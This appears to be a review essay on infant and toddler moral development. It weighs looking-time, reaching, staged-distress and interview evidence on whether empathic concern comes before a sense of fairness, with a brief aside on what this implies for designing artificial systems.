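# Concern for suffering and concern for fairness in early childhood: which comes first, and what follows for artificial systems

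## What would it mean for concern for suffering to come before concern for fairness?

Moral development research studies how children come to care about other people and form views on how people should treat each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the usual outline. Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry. By their second birthday, most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress, and by their third, they judge that hitting is wrong and try to share things fairly. At first glance, concern for suffering comes before concern for fairness, but this order may reflect how children develop, how psychologists test them, or both.

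Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025), in *Early empathy development*, staged accidents for children of 9 and 18 months in Uganda and the UK, such as a mother hitting her finger with a toy hammer and acting hurt, and looked for worried faces and attempts to comfort. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, showed nine-month-olds a woman giving two cookies to one puppet and none to another, and timed how long they looked. The question is whether a child minds about the hurt finger before minding about the puppet with no cookie. "Minding" could mean almost anything in either case, so it needs to be defined before the ages can be compared.

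### Pain, shares and "ought"

A baby who cries when another baby cries may only have caught the emotion, which psychologists call emotional contagion. This does not imply concern for the other baby. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* describes emotional contagion as automatic and possible without a clear distinction between self and other. A child in self-distress is upset on her own account by another's distress. She wants comfort for herself, and sucks her thumb, rocks or freezes. Empathic concern is an emotional response directed at the other person's distress, shown by a worried face, close attention and sympathetic sounds or gestures.

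Seeing someone get hurt can cause a child to feel either empathic concern for that person or distress of their own. Bullinger, Christner and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in empathy‐related responses in early childhood*, follow the psychologist Martin Hoffman in describing children who are so overwhelmed by another's pain that they turn away from the victim and focus on their own bad feeling. In this report, only empathic concern counts as concern for suffering. If contagious crying counted too, concern for suffering would begin on the first day of life.

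Third-party evaluation means favouring or disfavouring someone because of how they treated another person, when one has nothing at stake. A baby who reaches for a puppet that helped rather than one that got in the way may be doing this. A baby who picks the puppet that shared equally may be doing it too, so third-party evaluation is relevant to both concern for suffering and concern for fairness.

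Distributive fairness is fairness in how people divide goods. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, separate it from fairness in procedures and in punishment. It has at least three versions: equality gives everyone the same, merit gives in proportion to effort or performance, and need gives most to whoever lacks most. These easily conflict. If one of two children carried all the chalk outside and the other has none at home, equality would split the chalk evenly, merit would give more to the first child, and need would give more to the second. Infant studies have mostly tested equality, with some work on merit in toddlers. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) reviewed the field in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* and knew of no study that had tested need in infants.

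Fairness also requires someone to do the dividing. Surian and colleagues remark that a natural disaster can be bad but not unfair. Suffering doesn't require anyone to have done wrong, as the example of the mother with the toy hammer shows.

Finally, a deontic concept is a concept of what is required, permitted or forbidden. Obligation, right and fair share are deontic concepts, but pain and "the same amount" are not.

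### Hitting and pyjamas

The standard test for whether a child sees a rule as moral comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began this work in the 1970s. Turiel thought that small children already draw the moral–conventional distinction, between rules about how to treat people (no hitting) and rules that coordinate a group (no pyjamas at school). Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading theorists before him, had held that young children see all rules alike, as things adults impose.

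The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how interviewers test whether a child treats a rule as moral or conventional. The interviewer tells a short story in which, for example, one child pushes another off a swing, and asks whether that was wrong. The interviewer then asks whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a different school, in another country, or in the past, and why. The child treats the rule as moral if they say the push is wrong everywhere, whatever the principal thinks, and mention that it hurts. If they say that pyjamas would be fine with the principal's permission or at another school, they are treating the rule against pyjamas as conventional. Many interviewers also ask how bad the act is, because preschoolers tend to rate moral wrongs as more serious. *Preschoolers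 Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* lists severity, independence from authority, and breadth of application as the marks of a moral wrong in children's eyes.

By their fourth birthday, most children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones when asked about acts such as hitting. But the test has weaknesses. Turiel took its criteria from philosophers who never agreed on them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether they pick out moral judgements at all. Researchers who asked about whipping and slavery instead of playground shoving found a much less consistent pattern, though critics dispute their methods too. The question about authority can also fail with the age group that matters here. Most of the four-year-olds Yucel and colleagues interviewed said that a teacher's permission would not excuse conventional breaches, such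 as wearing pyjamas to school, either.

A bigger problem here is that Turiel defined the moral domain as covering "justice, rights and welfare" together. Hitting and unfair sharing therefore both count as moral violations before any child is tested. The great majority of the stories in this research have an obvious victim, and a child who passes the test with a story about hitting has not yet shown how they judge unfair sharing.

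### Four meanings of "first"

The claim that concern for suffering comes first could mean any of four things. The plainest is that children show it at a younger age. It could also mean that a child who disapproves of both hitting and taking more than a fair share of chalk judges hitting to be worse. It could mean that concern for suffering takes fewer examples or less teaching to acquire. Or it could mean that children build the idea of fairness out of concern for suffering and could not acquire it otherwise.

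Concern for suffering could appear earlier than concern for fairness without being its foundation, more serious, or easier to learn. Most children walk before they talk, but speech is not built from walking. How serious a wrong seems also has little to do with when a child learns about it. A child may learn to say "please" before learning not to steal and still come to think stealing much worse, and adults who have understood both suffering and fairness for decades still rank a punch as worse than a stingy share. Onset is a poor guide to ease as well, because it depends on opportunity. Babies often see people bump their knees, while an only child may not have to divide sweets until much later and may then learn to do it in an afternoon.

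If concern for fairness grows out of concern for suffering, children must care about suffering by the time they care about fairness. Finding concern for fairness first, with a test that could have detected either, would therefore count heavily against this claim, while finding concern for suffering first would leave it open.

If children develop concern for suffering before concern for fairness, that is a reason for designers of artificial systems to start with concern for suffering only if it is easier to acquire or if concern for fairness builds on it. The age at which a concern appears is not a reason by itself.

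### The contrast is not clean

The claim that concern for suffering comes before concern for fairness combines two contrasts. The first is between two subjects, pain and how things are shared. The second is between two attitudes, a feeling or expectation and a judgement about what people must do. "You must not hit" is about suffering, but it is as much a judgement of this kind as "you must share". A nine-month-old who looks longer when one puppet gets both cookies may simply have expected each puppet to get one, much as she expects a dropped box to fall, without any thought that the cookies must be shared.

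Someone who compares a baby's worried face with a four-year-old's "that's not fair" and concludes that concern for suffering comes before concern for fairness may have found only that feelings come before judgments about what ought to happen.

Surian and colleagues think infants may have a core concept of justice, and they side with theorists who hold that infants already represent fair sharing as an obligation. Yet they concede that a preference or an expectation need not involve any sense of obligation, and that the evidence for obligation in infancy is inconclusive. Infants do seem to expect onlookers to reward a fair distributor, but people also reward those they merely like. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, apply a stricter standard. They hold that infants have precursors of morality, and that children begin to judge acts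 as right or wrong at three or four. Adopting this standard would not settle which concern comes first, because it rules out moral judgements in infancy about harm as well as fairness.

Concern for suffering and concern for fairness also overlap. Surian and colleagues open their review with a small girl on her way to kindergarten, who complains that it isn't fair for the teacher to have favourites. Her father, one of the three authors, points out that the teacher is the boss. She thinks about it and replies, "Because the other children will feel bad!" Her reason for calling it unfair is that it causes suffering. Sharing by need also involves both concerns, since it favours whoever is worst off. "Harm" in the interviews is broader than suffering, since Yucel and colleagues count tearing up another child's picture along with hitting, pushing and pulling hair.

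### What the measures can show

Most evidence from the first year of life comes from looking time. In the violation-of-expectation method, an infant watches some introductory events, then sees an expected ending and an unexpected one, while an observer times each look until the infant turns away. Researchers take longer looking at the unexpected ending as a sign that the infant expected the other one. A longer look is weak evidence by itself, because the unexpected ending may also be visually newer or more lopsided. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, defend the method but insist on controls. In one of their examples, infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand let go of a box in midair and the box stayed where it was. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box. In studies of sharing, the equivalent control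 replaces the recipients with lifeless objects, which cannot be treated unfairly.

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. The infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Visual novelty alone had an effect of about the same size. The effect of unexpected events varied with the infants' age, while the effect of visual novelty varied with how thoroughly the experimenters had familiarised them with the display, so surprise is probably not just a response to visual novelty. The evidence on whether weak results had gone unpublished was mixed, and the studies tested expectations about how objects behave and how agents pursue goals, not about how resources are divided.

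Paulus (2022) would drop the method because it rests on too many questionable assumptions. The pooled figures are decent evidence that the effect isn't noise, but they answer Paulus less well, because he also questions how much anyone can infer from the effect. Even on the most favorable reading, a longer look shows what an infant expected to happen, not what the infant approved of.

Reaching comes closer to measuring approval. The infant watches two puppets behave differently, and an experimenter then offers both to see which one the infant reaches for. But Dahl and Killen point out that the result is relative, since an infant can prefer the helpful puppet without thinking the other one bad. Infants also choose between puppets based on which foods the puppets like. Researchers still disagree about whether the best-known reaching results replicate.

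Staged distress allows researchers to measure a child's response in more detail. In the version that Bullinger and colleagues used with three- to six-year-olds, the experimenter lets a clipboard snap on a finger and then acts out pain through seven scripted cues, ten seconds apart. Coders who do not know the hypotheses score the video on two scales from 0 to 3, one for empathic concern and one for self-distress (where 3 means crying). The two scales distinguish a concerned child from one who is only upset. With infants, a neutral control is just as important, since a baby may frown just because an adult has stopped paying attention. Vreden and colleagues therefore had the adult suffer the same accident without showing pain, while staying equally unresponsive. Even with this control, they acknowledge that a worried face could be contagion, and they trust comforting more as a sign of concern.

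A similar test for fairness is hard to design, because a person who hurts a finger winces, while a puppet that gets no cookie usually shows no reaction. Yucel and colleagues similarly note that the harm of hitting is easy to see, while the harm of unequal sharing is often indirect. They use the term "harm salience" for how visible the victim's hurt is in a description of a wrong.

Costly behaviour means giving up something the child wants, such as a toy, a sweet or playing time. Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, gave the same infants both a looking-time test and a chance to share, which is useful because the two measures need not agree. From about age three, children endorse equal shares but often keep the larger share for themselves. This is an example of the well-known knowledge–behaviour gap, the difference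 between endorsing a norm and following it when that means giving something up. A child may know the rule and still keep her sweets, or may hand them over with no rule in mind, just because she enjoys giving.

Interviews are the best evidence that a child has a concept of "ought", because the child can say that an act is wrong and would still be wrong if it were allowed. Yucel and colleagues played children short videos with lines such as "This child hit this child" and "This child took more chalk than this child", asked "How nice or bad is that?", and had them answer by pointing to a nine-point scale. Children need language and practice with the scale to do this, so when interviews date a concept to age three, that age partly reflects when children can first be interviewed.

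Recorded speech is another source of evidence. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched for moral words in 384,695 utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six. The transcripts came from CHILDES, a public archive of conversations between children and their caretakers. Human judges and software separated "fair" as used about sharing from "fair" as in "science fair". These conversations are useful because they weren't staged, but children can only use the words they know, and they tend to talk about what the adults talk about. The paper also counts "help" as a word for care, and one of its examples is "help me", which hardly shows concern for somebody else.

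### How a change of measure reverses the order

If we date fairness by looking time and harm by interview, fairness comes first by more than two years. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues put fairness at nine months, whereas children are about three when they say in interviews that hitting is wrong even if adults allow it.

Swapping the measures puts concern for harm first, even though the children are the same. Infants of five or six months reach for helpful puppets over unhelpful ones, if those results hold up. In interviews, children endorse equal sharing from around three, but at four they still rated unequal taking no worse than wearing pyjamas to school. Concern for harm therefore appears two and a half years earlier on the lenient criterion, which requires only that children endorse equal sharing. The gap is larger on the strict criterion, which requires them to rate unequal taking as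 worse than breaking a convention.

Published comparisons of when care and fairness emerge sometimes make the mistake of using a different measure for each. Ramezani and colleagues assembled a timeline from earlier research in which care comes before fairness. The age for care came from infants' preferences between helpers and hinderers, and the age for fairness mostly from looking times. They call the timeline approximate and caution that looking, reaching and explicit judgement are very different measures. A current dispute among infant researchers involves a similar problem. According to Surian and colleagues, Woo and Hamlin concluded in 2022 that aversion to harm starts earlier, because infants prefer helpers in the first year and prefer fair distributors only in the second. Surian and colleagues reply that infants expect equal shares by four months, and also cite newer studies that found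 a preference for fair distributors at four and nine months. Woo and Hamlin's argument is about preferences, so the newer studies address it, but the finding about expectations does not.

Sorting the evidence by measure gives twelve cells, and a comparison of ages is safest along a row.

| Kind of measure | Concern for suffering | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Looking time | Longer looking when one character hurts or thwarts another against expectation | Longer looking when one recipient gets more |
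| Reaching | Choosing the helper over the hinderer | Choosing the equal divider over the unequal one |
| Coded reactions to a staged event | Worried face and sympathetic sounds at someone's pain | Upset or protest at an unequal division |
| Costly behaviour | Giving something up to relieve another's distress | Giving something up to even out the shares |
| Interview | Hitting is wrong; how bad, whoever allows it, and where | Taking more is wrong; how bad, whoever allows it, and where |
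| Recorded speech | "Hurt", "help", "safe" | "Fair", "cheating" |

Even along a row, the two scenes can differ in difficulty. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues used two cookies and two puppets because they suspected that young infants would show an expectation of equal shares only under very simple conditions. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* cites one study that found no such expectation at six or nine months and another that found it at ten. An age of onset is therefore the youngest age for which someone has devised a scene that infants can follow, and a simpler scene can lower it.

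## When do children first respond to another person's distress?

In 1971, Simner played several sounds to three-day-old babies. They cried most at the recorded cry of a baby about their own age, and less at white noise, an artificial cry or the cry of an older infant. Other teams have since repeated the result many times. Psychologists disagree about what it means and what to call it. *The role of empathy in shared intentionality* lists the terms "reflexive crying", "empathic distress" and "distress crying".

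*Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* describes an old explanation from psychoanalysts, who thought that babies have a blurred boundary between themselves and others, and so mistake another baby's distress for their own. Researchers tested this by playing newborns recordings of their own crying and another baby's. A baby who could not tell the difference should react equally to both, but newborns cried sooner at the other baby's. They can evidently tell the two sounds apart, but this does not show that they know another baby is unhappy.

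### Contagion or an unpleasant noise

Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019), in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, doubt that newborns respond to emotion. They point out that calm newborns cry much more at another newborn's cry than at an older infant's, although the older infant's cry also expresses suffering and adults respond to it with empathy. They suspect that newborns simply find the sound of a newborn's cry unpleasant. Sounds can upset people without expressing emotion. When adults rated 75 sounds for unpleasantness from 0 to 9, a knife scraping on a bottle scored 8.1 and a baby's cry 5.9.

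One weakness of the argument is that newborns' cries are lower in pitch than older infants' cries, and the adults generally disliked higher-frequency sounds more. Newborns may not share the adults' dislikes, but if they do, the older infant's cry should upset them more than a newborn's, not less.

Ruffman and colleagues showed 52 two-year-olds and 61 adults one-minute videos of a baby crying, laughing or babbling, and of an expressionless baby with white noise. Coders who did not know which video was playing rated how happy and how sad each viewer's face looked. The adults looked sadder while watching the crying baby than during any other video, but the toddlers reacted to the crying much as they did to the white noise.

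Because infants can react without showing it on their faces, Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, filmed them with a thermal camera, which detects the small changes in skin temperature that accompany emotional arousal. They tested 313 infants aged 10 and 11 months in a Ugandan city, a rural part of Uganda and the north-east of England. Each infant heard a minute of crying and a minute of either laughing, babbling or an artificial siren that rose and fell in loudness as crying does. The infants' nose temperature changed more during crying than during babbling or the siren. Their faces also showed more distress at crying than at the siren, but by only 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

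Laughter changed nose temperature about as much as crying did, so this measure detects arousal in general. The siren comparison is good evidence that infants respond to a cry as more than an unpleasant noise by the end of the first year, but it provides little evidence about newborns. Vreden and colleagues add that the early experiments played cries for four to six minutes and that babies became upset only after two or three, so some of their crying may have come from sensory overload. Even if newborns do become distressed because another baby is distressed, this is emotional contagion rather than concern for the other baby.

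### Hoffman's sequence

Martin Hoffman treated the newborn's cry as the first step towards concern. His theory, which he developed from the 1970s onwards, divides the growth of empathy into stages that depend on what the child understands about herself and other people.

The first stage lasts roughly the first year. Another person's distress upsets the baby, but she cannot tell it apart from her own, so she cries or looks for comfort. Hoffman called this "egocentric empathic distress". The second stage begins towards the middle of the second year, when the child comes to understand that she is a separate person. She can now recognise that the distress is someone else's, and her own distress gives way to empathic concern. *Empathy in Toddlers* describes a similar sequence with a step in between, at about one year, when children begin to attend to another person's feelings.

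Psychologists usually test for this sense of self with a mirror. An adult secretly puts a red dot on the child's nose and places her in front of the mirror. If she touches her own nose, she has recognised herself.

*The Nature of Empathy* explains why a child might need to pass this test before she can care about somebody's sore finger. To respond with concern, she must know that the distress is the other person's, even when she is upset too, and that this person may need something different from what she would need herself. To help, she must also control her own distress. Some early findings fit this account. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that 24-month-olds showed interest and concern towards a crying doll, while 12-month-olds did not. It also reports that two-year-olds who were better at distinguishing self from other responded more empathically to a distressed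 child, even after the researcher corrected for age.

Researchers can test Hoffman's theory by following the same children over time. If it is right, babies should show self-distress but no concern in their first year, and in the second year concern should appear and self-distress should fall. Children who recognise themselves in the mirror should also show more concern than children of the same age who do not.

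For decades, few researchers checked the first prediction, because those who accepted the theory began their studies with children in their second year. There were hints that this was too late. Charles Darwin had reported that his son, at six months, showed apparent sympathy when the boy's nurse pretended to cry.

### The case for concern at three months

Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler (2011), in *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months*, observed 37 infants while their mothers pretended to be in distress and while the infants watched a video of a distressed baby. The researchers used an accelerated longitudinal design, in which overlapping age groups each cover part of the age range. The infants showed modest concern before their first birthday, and it increased only gradually afterwards. They rarely became distressed themselves. Infants who showed more empathy in the first year,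 particularly at 10 months, did more to help or comfort others in the second.

These results contradict Hoffman, but 37 infants is a small sample, and the study had no control condition to rule out a reaction to the mother's inattention.

In *Caring babies*, Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems. They visited 165 infants from the Jerusalem area at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months, and 147 remained at the end. At each visit, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee and acted out pain for a minute, avoiding the infant's eyes so as not to invite a response. The mother did the same after pretending to hit her finger with a pounding toy. The infant also watched a 50-second video of a crying baby. For comparison, the mother read aloud from a school science textbook, and the infant watched a video of a baby babbling.

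Coders scored each infant from 0 to 3 on several scales. They scored concern, the affective component, only if the infant looked at the victim at least on and off. A very brief sobering of the face scored 0.5, a slight frown or sad look scored 1, a longer and usually stronger expression scored 2, and intense, prolonged sympathy or sadness scored 3. For the cognitive component, coders scored "inquiry", such as looking back and forth between the mother's face and her finger or making questioning sounds. The behavioural component was any attempt to help or comfort. Coders scored self-distress on a separate scale.

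At three months, infants averaged 0.64 for concern when someone was in distress and 0.25 in the neutral scenes. At six months, the averages were 1.02 and 0.27. Both differences are large, at about 1.0 and 1.8 standard deviations of the infants' difference scores, based on a rough calculation from the reported t-tests. Inquiry also rose when someone was in distress, but by less. Self-distress was no higher than in the neutral scenes at either age, and about two thirds of the three-month-olds showed none.

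Davidov and colleagues checked whether the coders had read concern into the infants' faces because they could hear the moaning and crying in the recordings. A coder who did not know what the infants were watching scored 120 silent clips of six-month-olds that showed only the infant. This coder still gave much higher scores for concern in the distress scenes, and the scores did not differ significantly from the original ones. This shows that the infants really did make different faces in the distress scenes, but not that those expressions were concern.

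Many of the infants also smiled during at least one distress scene, 69% of them at three months and 83% at 12 months. Some smiles seemed to come from confusion or unease, and others looked like attempts to engage the person in distress. Infants who smiled more did not show less concern, so there is no reason to think they were enjoying the other person's distress. But a frown at someone in pain, like a smile, can mean several things.

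Average concern rose from 0.63 at 3 months to 1.29 at 18 months, growing fastest in the first half year and levelling off in the second year. Self-distress stayed low throughout. This pattern is close to the opposite of what Hoffman predicted. Attempts to help or comfort did increase in the second year. None of the infants made them at 3 or 6 months, but 14% did at 12 months and 41% did at 18 months.

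Individual differences in concern were moderately stable. The correlation between infants' concern at 3 months and at 18 months was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Between 12 and 18 months it was 0.51. From 3 months onwards, infants who showed more concern for their mothers also tended to show more for the experimenter and the crying baby. Inquiry was much less stable over time.

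Early scores also predicted which infants would help or comfort someone at 18 months, but not consistently across ages. Each extra point of concern at six months almost tripled the odds of helping or comforting. At three months, the combined score for concern and inquiry narrowly missed statistical significance, and only a follow-up test of inquiry alone was significant. The combined score at 12 months did not predict helping or comforting.

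Davidov and colleagues conclude that infants are capable of both concern and self-distress from the first months of life. Which one an infant shows depends, as in adults, on whether she can control her own arousal. On this account, children do not have to outgrow self-distress before they can care.

### The case for the second year

Markus Paulus, a critic of looking-time methods, thinks a mother reading a textbook aloud is too dull a comparison for someone hurting their knee. Unlike reading aloud, hurting a knee is sudden and emotional, so a baby who furrows her brow at it may only be surprised. In *When do children begin to care for others?*, Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024) therefore compared children's responses to a person in pain with their responses to a person laughing.

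Paulus and colleagues in Munich recruited 127 infants and tested them at 6 and 18 months, with a random half also tested at 10 months and the other half at 14. By 18 months, 97 remained. The experimenter bumped her foot and acted out pain for a minute. In the control scene, she pretended to read a funny book and laughed for a minute. Mothers also acted out pain, but only the experimenter acted out laughter, because many mothers could not laugh convincingly in a pilot study. The team used the Jerusalem team's coding scheme to compare results, though they doubted that its lowest scores measured concern. They scored concern as 0 whenever the infant's expression came with crying from self-distress.

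The table shows average concern, on the 0-to-3 scale, both when the experimenter was in pain and during the control scenes. The Munich figures after six months come from adding up the changes Paulus and colleagues estimated between ages.

| Age | Jerusalem: experimenter in pain | Jerusalem: neutral scenes | Munich: experimenter in pain | Munich: experimenter laughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.72 | 0.25 | – | – |
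| 6 months | 1.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 10 months | – | – | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 12 months | 1.24 | – | – | – |
| 14 months | – | – | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 18 months | 1.33 | – | 1.22 | 0.07 |

Six-month-olds in Munich showed more concern at pain than at laughter, but the difference, though statistically significant, was only 0.17 points. It became large between 10 and 14 months. At six months, infants' inquiry did not differ between the two scenes, and by 10 months they were more curious about the laughing experimenter than the injured one. Close attention to a person in pain is therefore poor evidence of concern at this age, because infants also look closely at people who are laughing.

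Paulus and colleagues have other reasons to doubt the early scores. At six months, infants who scored higher for concern also tended to score higher for self-distress, with a correlation of 0.42 when the experimenter was in pain. This correlation had disappeared by 10 months. Concern for the experimenter was also unrelated to concern for the mother until 18 months, whereas an infant with a general capacity for concern should show it toward both. They conclude that young infants react to other people's emotions in ways that may later develop into concern, and that concern itself emerges between 14 and 18 months.

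The laughing scene is a better control than the textbook for ruling out surprise, but nobody knows how to make laughter exactly as arousing as pain. The experimenter also laughed steadily for the whole minute, while the acted pain died down after 30 seconds. The scenes came in a fixed order, and some six-month-olds missed the laughing one because of fussiness or experimenter error.

### Data or definition

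Much of the dispute is about what counts as concern. Both teams found that six-month-olds respond more to a person in pain than to a control, and that this response is usually faint. Davidov and colleagues count a brief sobering of the face, directed at the victim, as weak concern. Paulus and colleagues think this expression could equally show surprise, stress or emotional contagion, and they want unambiguous signs of concern.

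Early scores predict later comforting, and Davidov and colleagues take this as a sign that the early reactions were already concern. Paulus and colleagues reply that infants who are more easily touched by other people's emotions may develop more concern later, once they can turn that arousal into sympathy. Both explanations lead to the same correlation, so it does not decide between them.

But the teams' data also differ. On nominally the same scale, six-month-olds in Jerusalem scored more than three times as high as those in Munich when an experimenter was in pain. By 18 months, the two samples were almost level. The Jerusalem experimenter sat directly in front of the infant, while the Munich one was about two metres away, and distance may matter more to a younger baby. The Munich coders may also have been stricter about faint expressions, which are most of what a six-month-old shows. Self-distress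 stayed flat in Jerusalem, but in Munich it rose at 14 months and then dropped. Jerusalem infants who showed more concern showed no more self-distress than the others. New definitions cannot remove these differences, but a joint study could if it used the same actors, both control scenes and one set of coders.

The evidence against Hoffman's claim about mirror self-recognition is stronger than the evidence against his timetable. Paulus and colleagues gave 73 of their 18-month-olds the red-dot test, and 45% passed. Those who passed showed no more concern for the experimenter than those who failed. They showed slightly more for their mothers, but the result was significant only with a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. Concern had also risen steeply by 14 months, although most of the children still failed the test at 18 months. Ruffman and colleagues report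 that, in earlier research, children's concern correlated with their mothers' answers about whether they recognised themselves, but not with their results on actual recognition tests.

Davidov and colleagues think that concern requires only an implicit sense of the difference between self and other, such as newborns show when they react differently to their own cry and another baby's. This may not be enough, since a baby could tell two cries apart without knowing whose distress she is feeling. But even if concern begins in the second year, there is little evidence that a child must first recognise herself in a mirror.

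Researchers still disagree about when concern for others emerges. *Empathy development from birth to three* (Davidov, Roth-Hanania and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 years of research, describes an "ongoing theoretical debate" about the age. *Developing kind emotions in caring environments* (Speidel, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2026) finds growing evidence for infancy but notes that some researchers still put the start between 18 and 24 months. Orlitsky also worked on the Jerusalem study, so neither review comes from a neutral party.

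Researchers disagree about which component of empathy comes first. Speidel and colleagues write that most scholars think children share other people's emotions before they understand them, but *Head before heart* states in its subtitle that cognitive empathy emerges first. A peer reviewer of that paper objected to its assumption that emotional contagion grows directly into affective empathy, and cited the 2025 review as evidence that research has since challenged this view.

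Infants appear to respond to distress in particular by six months, and probably by three. By 14 to 18 months, the response is clear enough that both camps call it concern. The choice of date affects the comparison with fairness, because concern comes before the earliest reports that infants expect equal shares if it begins at three months, but after them if it begins at 14 months or later. Those reports, however, measure what infants expect rather than what they feel. Even then, empathy is still developing. Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (2008), in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, followed 409 pairs of twins and found that empathy kept increasing from 14 to 36 months.

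### Beyond Israel, Germany and the United States

Most of these infants grew up in cities in rich countries, but Vreden and colleagues ran their staged accidents in Uganda as well as the UK. The Ugandan families lived in villages at the edge of a rainforest and mostly farmed for their own needs. Earlier research in rural Africa had found that mothers often prefer calm, inexpressive babies, so there was reason to expect infants in the two countries to respond differently.

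Ugandan and British infants showed little difference in concern. At nine months, 37% of the Ugandan infants and 25% of the British ones showed a concerned face when their mother acted hurt. In the control scene without pain, only 3% and 5% did. Both groups spent similar proportions of the scene looking concerned, and this did not change between 9 and 18 months. As a check, a Ugandan researcher coded a fifth of the Ugandan recordings, and her judgements largely matched those of the British-based coder.

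These results support the view that concern begins in the first year, but the proportion of infants who appear to show it depends heavily on the threshold for counting it. In Jerusalem, all but 0.6% of six-month-olds received some score for concern across three scenes. In Uganda and the UK, most nine-month-olds showed no concerned expression in the single scene they saw. Unlike the six-month scores in Jerusalem, concern at nine months did not predict comforting at 18 months, though the sample was smaller and few infants comforted anyone.

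Vreden and colleagues also summarise two comparisons that include Asian children. In one, 19-month-olds in urban India and urban Germany responded similarly to an adult who was upset about a broken toy, but the researchers combined concern and comforting into one score, which could hide a difference in either. In the other, which used a similar scene, five-year-olds in Malaysia, Indonesia, Germany and Israel showed similar levels of concern, but the Malaysian and Indonesian children showed more self-distress and did less in response. These studies make it less likely that concern in the second year is limited to Western families. They don't show whether the same is true of concern at three months, for which the main evidence comes from Jewish families around Jerusalem, and Davidov and colleagues themselves call for replication in more diverse samples.

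## Do infants take sides between those who help and those who harm?

Studies of staged accidents place the first concern for others between 3 and 18 months, depending on the criteria used. Summaries of moral development often date care more exactly, to 5 or 6 months, but they base this on a different kind of experiment, in which babies watch one puppet help another while a third gets in its way. Ramezani and colleagues dated care this way in their timeline. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* (Chen, Martínez and Cheng, 2018) similarly opens its discussion of "early interpersonal harm sensitivity" with babies of 6 and 10 months who preferred a wooden character that pushed a red circle up a hill to one that pushed it down.

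Nobody in that scene cries or gets hurt. The early date holds only if babies really have this preference and the preference has something to do with harm.

### The hill

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the hill experiment in 2007. Babies watched a live puppet show in which a climber tried and failed to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a helper then bumped the climber up the hill, and in others a hinderer bumped it down. The scenes alternated until the baby lost interest, which Hamlin usually defines as looking half as long during the last three scenes as during the first three. The baby then chose between the helper and the hinderer by reaching for one.

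*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports that in a study by Hamlin and colleagues, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. The babies could have liked the helper, disliked the hinderer, or both, so Hamlin and colleagues also paired each character with a neutral one. Babies chose the helper over the neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer.

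Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suggested a simpler explanation. The climber bounced in the helping scenes, and babies may have preferred whichever character they saw with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, responded with new versions of the scenes that set bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that the preference depends on the climber gazing towards its goal. If so, babies treat the climber as trying to get somewhere, which a liking for bouncing would not explain.

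Later experiments suggested that babies make finer distinctions. Schlingloff and colleagues cite findings that infants prefer a character who tries and fails to help over one who tries and fails to hinder, and that they prefer a character who treats a former hinderer badly over one who helps it. The second finding fits poorly with concern for suffering, because the baby sides with the character who makes things worse for the hinderer. If the finding holds up, the preference looks more like a sense of what the hinderer deserves, which is usually a matter of justice.

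### Sixteen out of 32

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the basic result. Hamlin and Wynn (2011) reported that 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another puppet open a box with a toy inside over a puppet that had hindered it. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried to repeat this in Budapest with two separate groups of experimenters. Neither the group that followed the original methods as closely as it could nor the group that made slight changes found a preference.

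Schlingloff and colleagues list further attempts with mixed results. One team using the hill scene found no significant preference in children aged 12 to 24 months, and another found none in infants aged 5 to 16 months. Two teams used a scene in which a puppet drops a ball and another puppet either gives it back or takes it away. One found a preference for the helper in children between one and three years old. The other found a weaker preference at 15 to 18 months and none in younger infants.

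Schlingloff and colleagues made it harder to blame their failed replication on mistakes in how they ran it. They used Brandon Woo and Hamlin's animations of the hill, sent Hamlin videos of their 24 pilot infants, and changed their procedure as she suggested. They began the main experiment only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. The journal also agreed to publish the paper before seeing the results.

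Of the 32 infants, aged 14 to 16 months, 16 reached for the helper. There was no sign of a hidden preference elsewhere in the data. Infants who had lost more interest in the animations, and so had presumably taken them in better, were no more likely to choose the helper. Including five infants whom the team had excluded for inattention brought the count to 20 of 37.

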